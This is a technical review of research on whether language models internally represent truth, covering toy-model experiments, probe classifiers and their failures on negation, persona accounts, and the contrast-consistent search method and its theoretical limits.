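The direction p₂ does not directly affect the output, because every unembedding vector is zero in that coordinate. The length of the state changes the prediction, and p₂ only lets a linear probe read that length.

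### Facts first, truth later

In further experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues let a one-layer network learn its embeddings and attention as well, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. The network memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches. It then gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even in false sequences. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the probability of the correct attribute in false sequences fell at roughly the same time. By then the network had seen about a million sequences, about 10,000 of them false.

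Such a delay makes sense, because a network can't detect a mismatch with a fact it hasn't stored, and because tracking truth helps so little at ρ = 0.99. The direction formed even later at ρ = 0.999, and never formed at ρ = 1. This supports the idea that the direction forms because it is useful, since a network that sees only true sequences gains nothing by tracking truth.

In the simpler network with fixed attention, however, the truth direction formed even at ρ = 1, when the training data contained no false sequences. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three steps of gradient descent are enough to produce the cancelling structure in W in a slightly simplified version of this network. So under fixed attention, the truth direction can form as a by-product of how the network stores facts, without co-occurring falsehoods. When the network could learn its attention at ρ = 1, it came to attend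 only to the current subject, so information about the first pair no longer reached the prediction.

### A truth direction without a word for "true"

The toy vocabulary has no verdict tokens such as "True" or "False". This matters most for the dispute with the log-odds view, because it leaves no u_True − u_False for the direction to match or feed into. No token counts as true by itself either, since "Paris" is correct after "France" and incorrect after "Japan". In the theory of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, every token reveals the value of every concept.

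The result shows that a truth direction can form even when a model doesn't have to choose between verdicts. A particular direction in Llama or Qwen could still encode such a choice, because those models also trained on questions with yes-or-no answers.

The toy direction does reflect a preference among output tokens, as a defender of the log-odds view could point out. But the preferred token changes with the subject, from "Berlin" to "Tokyo", whereas the log-odds view is about a preference for a fixed set of words.

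### Tests on larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small transformers with feed-forward blocks on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts and false variants. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. Again the models memorized the facts first and developed a truth direction later, and they came to predict the correct attribute with less confidence in false sequences. However, each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so we can't tell from this experiment whether different kinds of fact would share a direction.

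They also tested Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text. Each prompt contained sentences about the languages people speak, and the model had to complete the last one. After two false sentences, the loss on the correct language was 1.52 nats higher than after true ones, so its probability was about 4.5 times lower. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis predicts this effect, which appears in the names of languages rather than in verdicts such as "True" or "Yes".

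The model could also produce this effect without any general estimate of truth. The false sentences in the Llama-3 test all share one pattern, a person followed by a wrong language, and a model could continue that pattern or copy a language from it. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) found a similar kind of copying in prompts that show a model several worked examples with wrong answers. Attention heads in late layers copied false information from the earlier examples, and disabling these heads reduced the harm from the wrong answers.

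Ravfogel and colleagues tested the truth direction more directly by intervening on it. They multiplied the mass-mean direction at layer 11 of Llama-3-8B by 3 and added it to the states at that layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences. We wouldn't expect this if the direction fed into "True" and "Yes" and little else, as the narrow upstream claim holds. But the experiment covers one relation in one model. The direction also came from the same dataset, so it may encode something more specific than truth, such as how well a person and a language go together.

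To see when such a direction forms, they examined checkpoints of the open model Pythia-6.9B, which are copies saved throughout its training. At each checkpoint, they put facts after entirely true or entirely false context and measured how much more uncertain the model was after the false context. They also trained a probe to tell the two kinds of context apart.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra entropy after false context | Probe AUROC |
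|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The effect of false context kept growing after memorization had slowed, which loosely resembles the second phase in the toy network. But the two phases overlapped heavily, since the probe improved while the model was still learning most of its facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. They also found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia. The truth signal built up gradually over many layers, so Pythia probably computes it in some other way.

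The truth direction comes from training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared probes on Llama-3.1-8B with probes on a copy with random weights, using statements about classes of animals. The AUROC was 1.0 for the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 for the random one. This rules out the possibility that the probe creates the direction by itself, but every view in the dispute predicts this result.

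Context can also change the direction itself. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between truth vectors with and without a passage of context in four instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The angle was consistently larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. A model that updates an estimate of truth might well behave like this. But the change may instead lie in how the models prepare an answer, because the prompts told them to support or refute a statement and the paper measured the vectors just before they responded.

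### Truthful personas

A model could also estimate truth by inferring what kind of source produced the text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that sources fall into groups, which they call personas, with shared features such as a formal style or agreement with certain facts. A model that recognizes a truthful persona can predict that a source that is right about vaccines will also be right about the climate. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is a simple version of this idea without the clues from style. In the toy language, a model can recognize an unreliable source only by comparing its first claim with stored facts.

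Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes given only the model's states for the question predicted whether its answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65% at best. This is slightly better than chance, and it measures how well the probes predict the correctness of a future answer rather than the truth of a statement. Joshi and colleagues think the probes probably detect the question's style or a false assumption in it.

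They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80% of the questions. On the remaining questions, which were factually unrelated, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. A persona that governs truthfulness across topics would explain this transfer. But Joshi and colleagues point out that the correct answer in *TruthfulQA* is often "no", so the model may have partly learned to reject whatever a question assumes. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

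Their arithmetic experiments are better controlled. Small transformers learned equations from several named agents, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version of the data, some agents used the true meaning of nearly every operator and others nearly always used the false one. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. Probes that predicted whether the model would answer truthfully transferred better to new operators when the data included a truthful group. In a related test, a model extended an agent's truthfulness to an operator it had never seen that agent use, but only when the data included a truthful group.

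Joshi and colleagues also found that a probe on the model's last layer could recover both the true and the false answer, whichever agent was speaking. It recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the answers to an unrelated operation. They infer that the model computes both answers and then selects one according to the persona. This is close to what the latent-variable view requires, because the variable that selects the answer is separate from the answer itself. However, a token at the start of each equation names the agent, whereas a model trained on ordinary text has to infer the source from the text.

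Models seem to represent truth separately from what a persona would endorse. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that when models played people from a historical period, the direction separating falsehoods believed in that period from other falsehoods was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction. If the truth direction only encoded what the current speaker would endorse, the believed falsehoods should have stood out along it. However, the paper cautions that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

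### Truth, frequency and confidence

In the toy language, the correct attribute is defined as the one that most often follows a subject. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the truth that pretrained models encode as consistency with most of the training data. Such consistency matches the actual truth for capital cities but not for popular myths. *TruthfulQA* calls false answers that are likely under the training distribution "imitative falsehoods". If a myth appears more often than its correction, the toy mechanism would store the myth and register the correction as the mismatch.

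The entropy calculation doesn't depend on truth either. If false sequences always used the same wrong attribute for each subject, so that "France" always went with "Lima", a model that doesn't use T would give probability ρ to "Paris" and 1 − ρ to "Lima". Its average loss would be H₂(ρ), and a model that uses T would have a loss of zero, so the saving is the same as before. But T now indicates which of two consistent sources produced the text, and if ρ is 0.5, nothing in the data shows which source is the true one.

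In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from matching their frequency. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% for all model sizes, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the length of the solutions. Models slightly preferred the truth to one other false rule, so consistency may not be the whole explanation. Krestnikov measured only which solutions the models preferred, not their internal states. But the results suggest that next-token prediction doesn't favor truth as such, and that models prefer correct solutions mainly when the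 errors are unsystematic.

The signal could also be confidence. In the one-layer network, the truth direction measures the length of the state, which determines how sharply the model predicts the next token. Real models also adjust their confidence this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified neurons in the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B that change how certain the model is, mostly through normalization, with little effect on which token is most likely. In repeated text, such neurons made the models studied less certain, an effect unrelated to whether the text is true. In the toy language, only the truth of the first pair changes how predictable the last attribute is, so truth and confidence coincide. To separate them, we would need true statements with unpredictable continuations and false statements with predictable ones.

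Ravfogel and colleagues call their mechanism "one, and probably not a unique," way to produce a truth encoding, so large models may use another. Real text contains many relations and logical connections between facts, and its falsehoods are usually plausible rather than random. A more decisive experiment would keep the number of false statements in the training text the same but scatter them at random across documents. If the truth direction still formed, it wouldn't depend on false statements appearing together. Their synthetic experiments didn't test this, because the two attributes in a sequence were always true or false together. Testing it in a model like Llama-3-8B would require pretraining the model again on altered text.

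## The view that probes find correlates of truth

A probe can classify statements correctly without detecting truth if another property correlates with truth in the test statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised this objection against two early kinds of probe, CCS and a classifier from Azaria and Mitchell's (2023) *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

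Azaria and Mitchell had expected the classifier to work for much the same reason that the latent-variable view gives. They argued that a model is more likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" with text calling it a misconception, and "The Earth orbits the sun" with text about other planets.

### A classifier that failed on "not"

To train and test the classifier, Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, about half of them true. For most topics, they took true statements from a table and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, changing "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" to "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't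 succeed by learning facts about the test topic. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B, an early open model from Meta, and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B.

They also asked OPT-6.7B directly, by showing it three or five labeled examples and comparing its probabilities for "true" and "false". Its accuracy was only 54%. The activations held information that the answers did not, which may be evidence against the log-odds view or may only show that OPT was bad at this kind of question. On the same dataset, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that both the answer probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and probes on its activations reached an AUROC of at least 0.96.

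Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA-30B and again got good results on new topics. They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
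| Negated facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, after wider training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, after wider training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

The wider training added the affirmative statements on the test topic and negated statements on the other topic. This gave the classifier examples of "not" and the affirmative version of every test statement, but its accuracy was still no higher than 63%.

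The results below 50% are the most informative. A classifier that ranked the negated statements correctly but put its threshold in the wrong place would score at least about 50%, so this one must have ranked many of them backwards. A classifier that completely ignored "not" would score roughly 18% on the negated facts, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right before. The actual figures are between 18% and 50%, so the classifier either took some account of "not" or was just less reliable on negated sentences.

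Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifier probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that LLaMA-30B had no representation of truth. They looked only at late layers, and in LLaMA-2-7B the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier fell from 83% at the middle layer to 71% at the last. The inversion that Poulis and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also depended on the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* proposes that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) explains failure on negation geometrically, using t_G and t_P.

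### What labels cannot separate

Levinstein and Herrmann also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on negation. To train a probe, researchers need statements that the model is in a position to know and that they can label beyond dispute. This excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". The true statements that remain also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify, socially acceptable to assert and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" or "true and verifiable" would therefore score about as well as one that detected truth. Researchers can remove some of these correlations, for example by adding negations, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that they can't remove all of them and still label the data correctly.

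Mistakes in the labels make this worse, because a probe learns to predict the label. The scientific facts in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset include the claim that humans have five senses, which many people believe but is not clearly true. If this claim is labeled "true", a probe that tracks common belief has an advantage on it over a probe that tracks truth.

The argument is stronger for some properties than for others. Researchers can separate truth from common belief with popular myths, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Separating "true" from "true and verifiable" would require true statements that nobody can verify, and nobody could label those. This may not matter much in practice, since a model trained on human text usually can't learn such truths either. Acceptance by scientists is the most troubling case, because if a model inferred something true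 that scientists had not yet accepted, a probe for scientific acceptance would classify it as false. Researchers could not have included such examples in the probe's training data.

Outdated beliefs provide a partial test of this view. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used a probe to score false claims that people once believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. In versions of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned to play historical people, these claims scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that were accepted at the time and are still true. The fine-tuning had raised the outdated claims' scores by only 0.05. A probe that detected only truth should have scored them near 0 if the model knew they were false. So either the probe partly responds to something else, such as how often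 texts have asserted a claim, or the model is less sure about outdated science than about ordinary falsehoods.

Levinstein and Herrmann leave the latent-variable view open. They think that beliefs about the world might well help a model predict text, and that whether models have them is an empirical question. But they argue that finding an accurate probe is not enough to answer that question. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they hold that a pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it for its task, and it can be wrong. A probe's accuracy tests only the first condition. They compare the probe to someone who forecasts stock prices well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong about the market. The reversed forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't invest according to them.

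### Probable words and probable verdicts

One obvious correlate of truth is how probable a statement is as text. This is easy to confuse with the answer log-odds, but it is a different quantity, a sum over the statement's own words:

log P(statement) = sum over its tokens of log P(token | earlier tokens)

The model assigns each word a probability before reading it, while a verdict on whether the statement is true comes after the whole statement. For example, LLaMA-2-70B gives a high probability to the last word of "The city of Paris is not in France", although the statement is false.

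| Statement | Last word | Truth | Answer log-odds, if the model handles "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | Probable | True | Positive |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | Improbable | False | Negative |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | Probable | False | Negative |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | Improbable | True | Positive |

The probability of the last word and the answer log-odds agree on the two affirmative statements but disagree on the two negated ones. A probe that inverts on negations may therefore be measuring how likely the words are to appear together, but it can't be measuring the answer log-odds unless the model's answers also invert.

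The probability of a statement also depends on its length and on how common its words are. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7B assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates". But their classifier gave the false statement a score of 0.03 and the true one 0.62, so its scores didn't simply reflect the probability of the text.

But the probe's scores also depended somewhat on how natural a sentence was. It gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99 and "Kevin Durant is basketeer" a score of 0.05, although Azaria and Mitchell count both as true. When they tested it on 245 statements generated by OPT, it classified about 70% as true, while human judges rated 48.6% as true. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that it may classify any plausible sentence as true, which is close to the sceptics' diagnosis.

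### Controls for probable text

Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets with these objections in mind. Each dataset follows a fixed template, so little besides truth varies within it. For the city statements, they used each country about as often in the false statements as in the true ones, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. Other datasets compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, translate Spanish words, or join two city statements with "and" or "or".

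The negated sets separate truth from the probability of the text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and the text's log-probability went from 0.95 for the affirmative Spanish translations to −0.89 for the negated ones, a stronger reversal than for the city statements.

Marks and Tegmark then trained a probe to detect probable text. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The passages were not factual claims, so a probe trained to tell the two endings apart could learn probability but not truth. The probe separated true from false statements well in the Spanish translations, where truth and probability are correlated, but scored below chance on datasets where they are anti-correlated.

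The probe was right where probable text is true and wrong where probable text is false, so it had evidently learned to detect probability. The difference between rambling passages and short factual statements might have explained poor performance everywhere, but it doesn't explain this pattern. Truth probes that succeed on both kinds of set must be using something other than probability. Marks and Tegmark's interventions gave a less clear result, since adding the direction for probable text also shifted the models' verdicts.

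### Transfer across topics and model sizes

The other part of the reply to the sceptics is that truth probes transfer between very different statements. Marks and Tegmark trained probes for LLaMA-2-13B and 70B on number comparisons, and the probes then classified statements about Spanish translations well. The two kinds of statement share almost no words, so this result rules out many superficial correlates of truth.

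Transfer is also evidence that recall isn't the whole explanation. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness. A probe that detects whether the model has recalled a fact could separate true statements about cities from false ones. But comparing sixty-one with seventy-four doesn't require the model to recall a link between two names, so we wouldn't expect such a probe to transfer from numbers to vocabulary.

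Training probes on statements and their opposites improved their average transfer to other datasets. Marks and Tegmark explain this by features such as close association, which correlates with truth in statements like "Paris is in France" but with falsehood in statements like "Paris is not in France". Such a feature doesn't help predict the label when the training data contains both kinds of statement. For cities, most of the improvement was on negated Spanish translations, so the probe had mainly become better at handling "not". Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved transfer, even though the test sets were mostly about other things.

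In LLaMA-2-7B, the number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark infer that larger models represent more abstract concepts, which may include truth. Size alone doesn't explain why the earlier classifier failed, because LLaMA-30B is larger than LLaMA-2-13B. The late layers and the limited variety of negated training data are more likely causes.

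These results are strong evidence against probable text and word association as explanations for the probes in the larger LLaMA-2 models. They aren't evidence against the log-odds view, which predicts the same success. They also aren't evidence against the argument about labels, since the statements are all simple and uncontroversial. Marks and Tegmark tested their probes on more varied claims too, including a set that GPT-3 wrote and people labeled. But they kept only the claims on which the labelers agreed, so the claims labeled true in this set are also the ones people generally agree are true.

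### Unfamiliar wording and unusual speakers

A newer sceptical argument concerns wording. Haller and colleagues rewrote statements by adding typos and negations, using unusual word order, and translating them into French and Spanish. They then measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. In all four model families they tested, true and false statements became harder to separate as perplexity rose. They trained new probes on the rewritten statements, so the decline was not just a failure of old probes to transfer. The separation also declined for questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered correctly in a standard benchmark.

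This suggests that models represent truth less clearly when the wording is unfamiliar. It doesn't suggest that truth directions measure familiarity, because the rewriting makes true and false statements alike less familiar. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the model's own "true" or "false" answers deteriorated even faster than the probes did, so the model may simply be worse at judging garbled text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) measured familiarity by the probability of the object in a statement, such as the country where a city lies. True and false statements generally both scored higher than fictional ones, and synthetic ones scored lowest, so familiarity measured this way is a poor substitute for truth.

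Probes can also fail when a model speaks as a character. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026) collected 8,916 responses that three models generated, rather than read, while playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came with the same character prompt. If only the false answers come with such a prompt, a probe can appear to detect falsehood when it is detecting the character. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth varies independently of such confounding concepts.

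## Whether contrast-consistent search finds truth or the expected answer word

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to avoid the problems that come with labels. Truth is logically consistent, so the answer to a clear question can't be both "Yes" and "No". They searched for a direction with the same consistency and hoped that few other features in a model would have it.

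### One contrast pair, step by step

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the model's state at the last token of each text, x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No". These states differ partly because the texts end in different words and partly because one text is true and the other false. The difference in wording is easy to find but doesn't show which answer is true, so Burns and colleagues try to remove it by subtracting the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. They also rescale the states, which matters less.

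In this example with invented numbers, the first coordinate records which word the text ends in, and the second records whether that word fits the question.

| Question | After "Yes" | After "No" | "Yes", normalized | "No", normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | (5, 2) | (−5, −1) | (0, 2) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | (5, −2) | (−5, 1) | (0, −2) | (0, 1) |

The averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), so subtracting them removes the first coordinate and leaves the second. This works only if the correct answer is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. If "Yes" were always correct, the fit between word and question would also be part of the average, and normalization would remove it. Burns and colleagues avoid this by balancing their datasets.

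CCS then fits a probe p(x) = σ(θ · x + b), where σ is the logistic function, by minimizing the average of two losses over all pairs:

- consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0.

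With θ = (0, 1) and b = 0, the question about cats gets p(x⁺) = 0.88 and p(x⁻) = 0.27. The consistency loss is (0.88 − 0.73)², or about 0.02, and the confidence loss is 0.27², or about 0.07. Doubling θ changes the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.12 and reduces the total loss from 0.09 to 0.02. To get a verdict, CCS averages the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

verdict = ½ [p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)] = ½ (0.98 + 0.88) = 0.93

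This is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes". The same probe gives the sum a verdict of 0.07, so its answer is "No".

If we replace θ = (0, 2) with (0, −2), the total loss for the two questions stays the same but both verdicts reverse. CCS can sort questions into two groups, but it doesn't determine which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues report whichever assignment is more accurate, which uses one bit of information from the test labels. They suggest that classifying combined statements could settle this without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the group that the combined statement falls into must be the false one.

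### Truth or expectation?

A state that records whether the word fits the question may record that the completed claim is true, or only that the model had given the word a high probability before it appeared. The two usually coincide, because a competent model gives a high probability to the correct answer, such as "Yes" after "Are cats mammals?"

An expectation satisfies the CCS losses very well. Suppose the model considers only "Yes" and "No" as answers, and let the probe's output be the probability that the model had assigned to the appended word:

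p(x⁺) = P(Yes | question), p(x⁻) = P(No | question)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. The confidence loss is small whenever the model strongly favors one answer. The verdict is P(Yes | question), the model's own answer.

This is the log-odds view in another form. Let s be the model's log-odds of "Yes" over "No" at the end of the question. A direction that tracks whether the answer word was expected could have the value s after "Yes" and −s after "No". Normalization subtracts the average from each value, leaving two opposite numbers, and CCS would then answer "Yes" whenever s is above its average. So if CCS finds only the expected word, its answers should closely resemble the model's own answers after those are corrected for any general preference for one word.

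### Accuracy against the models' own answers

Burns and colleagues made almost this comparison. For their zero-shot baseline, they prompted a model without examples and took the more probable label as its answer. They calibrated this baseline by moving the threshold until each label made up half of the answers. They tested six models on ten datasets, which cover sentiment, topics, inference, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. The table gives average accuracies in percent. Logistic regression, which is trained on the correct labels, serves as a ceiling.

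| Model | Type | Zero-shot, calibrated | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | Encoder | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | Decoder | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | Encoder–decoder | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | Encoder–decoder | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | Encoder–decoder | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

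Burns and colleagues leave T0 out of the mean because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. The average advantage of CCS is four percentage points, most of it from T5. Of the models tested, only GPT-J is a decoder that reads text from left to right, like Llama or Qwen. An encoder takes in the whole text at once, and in an encoder–decoder model a separate decoder then writes the answer.

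The T5 result is evidence against a simple version of the expected-word account, since CCS was 12.7 points more accurate than the model's answers. However, the CCS probe used the encoder's states, while the answers came from the decoder, which may have made poor use of the information in those states. The RoBERTa and DeBERTa scores are weak evidence about expected words, because Burns and colleagues had fine-tuned both models to judge whether one sentence implies another and took the zero-shot answers from those judgments.

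Choosing between the two assignments also raises CCS's measured accuracy, because even a random direction can then score above 50%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured this effect on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which logistic regression was at least 90% accurate. On some easy datasets, random probes averaged 75%. CCS did better, and Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors. But comparing CCS with 50% is misleading when random probes score well above that.

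Later results for CCS are mixed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS, with the best layer and assignment, reached 67% accuracy on the math problems of GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. The paper introduces another method without labels, which reached 77%, 91% and 68% on the same benchmarks.

### Misleading prompts and misplaced labels

To separate what a model answers from what it represents, Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd answers before each question. One answer gave American life expectancy as 10 years, and another placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. They hoped the models would imitate the list and answer wrongly, while CCS would still recover the correct answers.

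| Model | Zero-shot: normal → misleading | CCS: normal → misleading |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 |

Only UnifiedQA's answers became much worse, so Huben (2022) argues in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* that the experiment barely tests CCS on the other five models. UnifiedQA's answers lost 9.5 points of accuracy, while CCS on its encoder's states stayed about as accurate. But CCS on the states of its decoder, which produces the answers, fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the answers did.

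It is less clear that the prompt made UnifiedQA favor false answers, because Burns and colleagues found that a list of correct answers had a similar effect. On film reviews, the list made "positive" and "negative" less probable and irrelevant words, including numbers, more probable. The prompt may simply have made the model worse at producing the right kind of answer. In that case, the encoder could still represent which label suits the review, whether that means the true label or the expected one.

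In another experiment, Burns and colleagues put the label before the review instead of at the end. They gave DeBERTa, this time without the fine-tuning, a sentence saying that the review below was positive or negative, followed by the review. CCS on the last token's state was 93.7% accurate, compared with 71.6% for a score based on the model's output at that token, so the probe wasn't just copying that output.

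This doesn't rule out expectation, because DeBERTa's encoder can compare the label with the review whatever their order. Its training also encourages such comparisons, because it hides most of the words that the model must predict but replaces some with random words. The model can recover the originals better if it detects which visible words don't belong, and that ability would also work well for detecting "positive" above a negative review.

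Roger tested the opposite case by adding text after the answer. In GPT-J's last layer, a full stop made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate. Logistic regression still worked, so the layer still contained the information, but CCS no longer found it. Eight layers earlier, the added text reduced CCS's accuracy less, and in UnifiedQA it did not reduce it at all. Roger's tentative explanation is that GPT-J's last layers keep mainly what helps to predict the next word. If so, CCS at the last layer is a poor test of the latent-variable view, because even a model that estimates truth might not keep the estimate prominent there.

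### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the losses

The expected word is only one of many alternatives to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS losses accept any yes-or-no feature of the question. Let h(q) be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, in any pattern. For example, h(q) could be 1 when the question contains the letter z. Define a probe by

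p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Then, for every question,

- consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0
- confidence loss = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because one of the two numbers is 0
- verdict = ½ [h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q)

So the probe has zero loss, and its classifications match h. A real probe uses a logistic function, which only approaches 0 and 1, so its loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it.

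A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly confident. Wherever a probe's classification differs from the one we want, we can replace both of its probabilities p with 1 − p. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum is still 0.1 away from 1, so the consistency loss doesn't change. The original confidence loss does change, because it rewards only probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that also rewards probabilities near 1, so the total loss stays the same.

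These theorems show that the losses alone don't single out truth. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), which studies CCS in Llama-2-7B, likewise notes that any binary variable would be expected to have the consistency property. The theorems don't show that CCS will find an arbitrary feature in practice, because a linear probe can only use features that the model's states encode linearly.

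The losses may not even be what makes CCS work. Burns and colleagues also tried taking the difference between the two normalized states of each pair and finding the direction in which these differences vary most. This uses no consistency loss, yet its average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain the similarity. Let X and Y be the values of the two normalized states along some direction. Both average zero, so

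Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

A probe is confident when X and Y are far from zero, which also makes the first two terms large. It is consistent when X and Y have opposite signs, which also makes the last term add to the variance. So both methods favor any feature that differs strongly within pairs.

Some such features may survive normalization by accident. Huben's example is a feature that is 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No" but occasionally has the wrong sign. If this happens in 1% of texts, normalization leaves 0.02 after most "Yes" endings and −0.02 after most "No" endings, so the sign still reveals the word. A probe on this feature would be consistent on nearly all pairs while predicting "Yes" for almost every question. Burns replied to Huben that the method doesn't seem to find such features in practice, and accuracy well above chance supports this.

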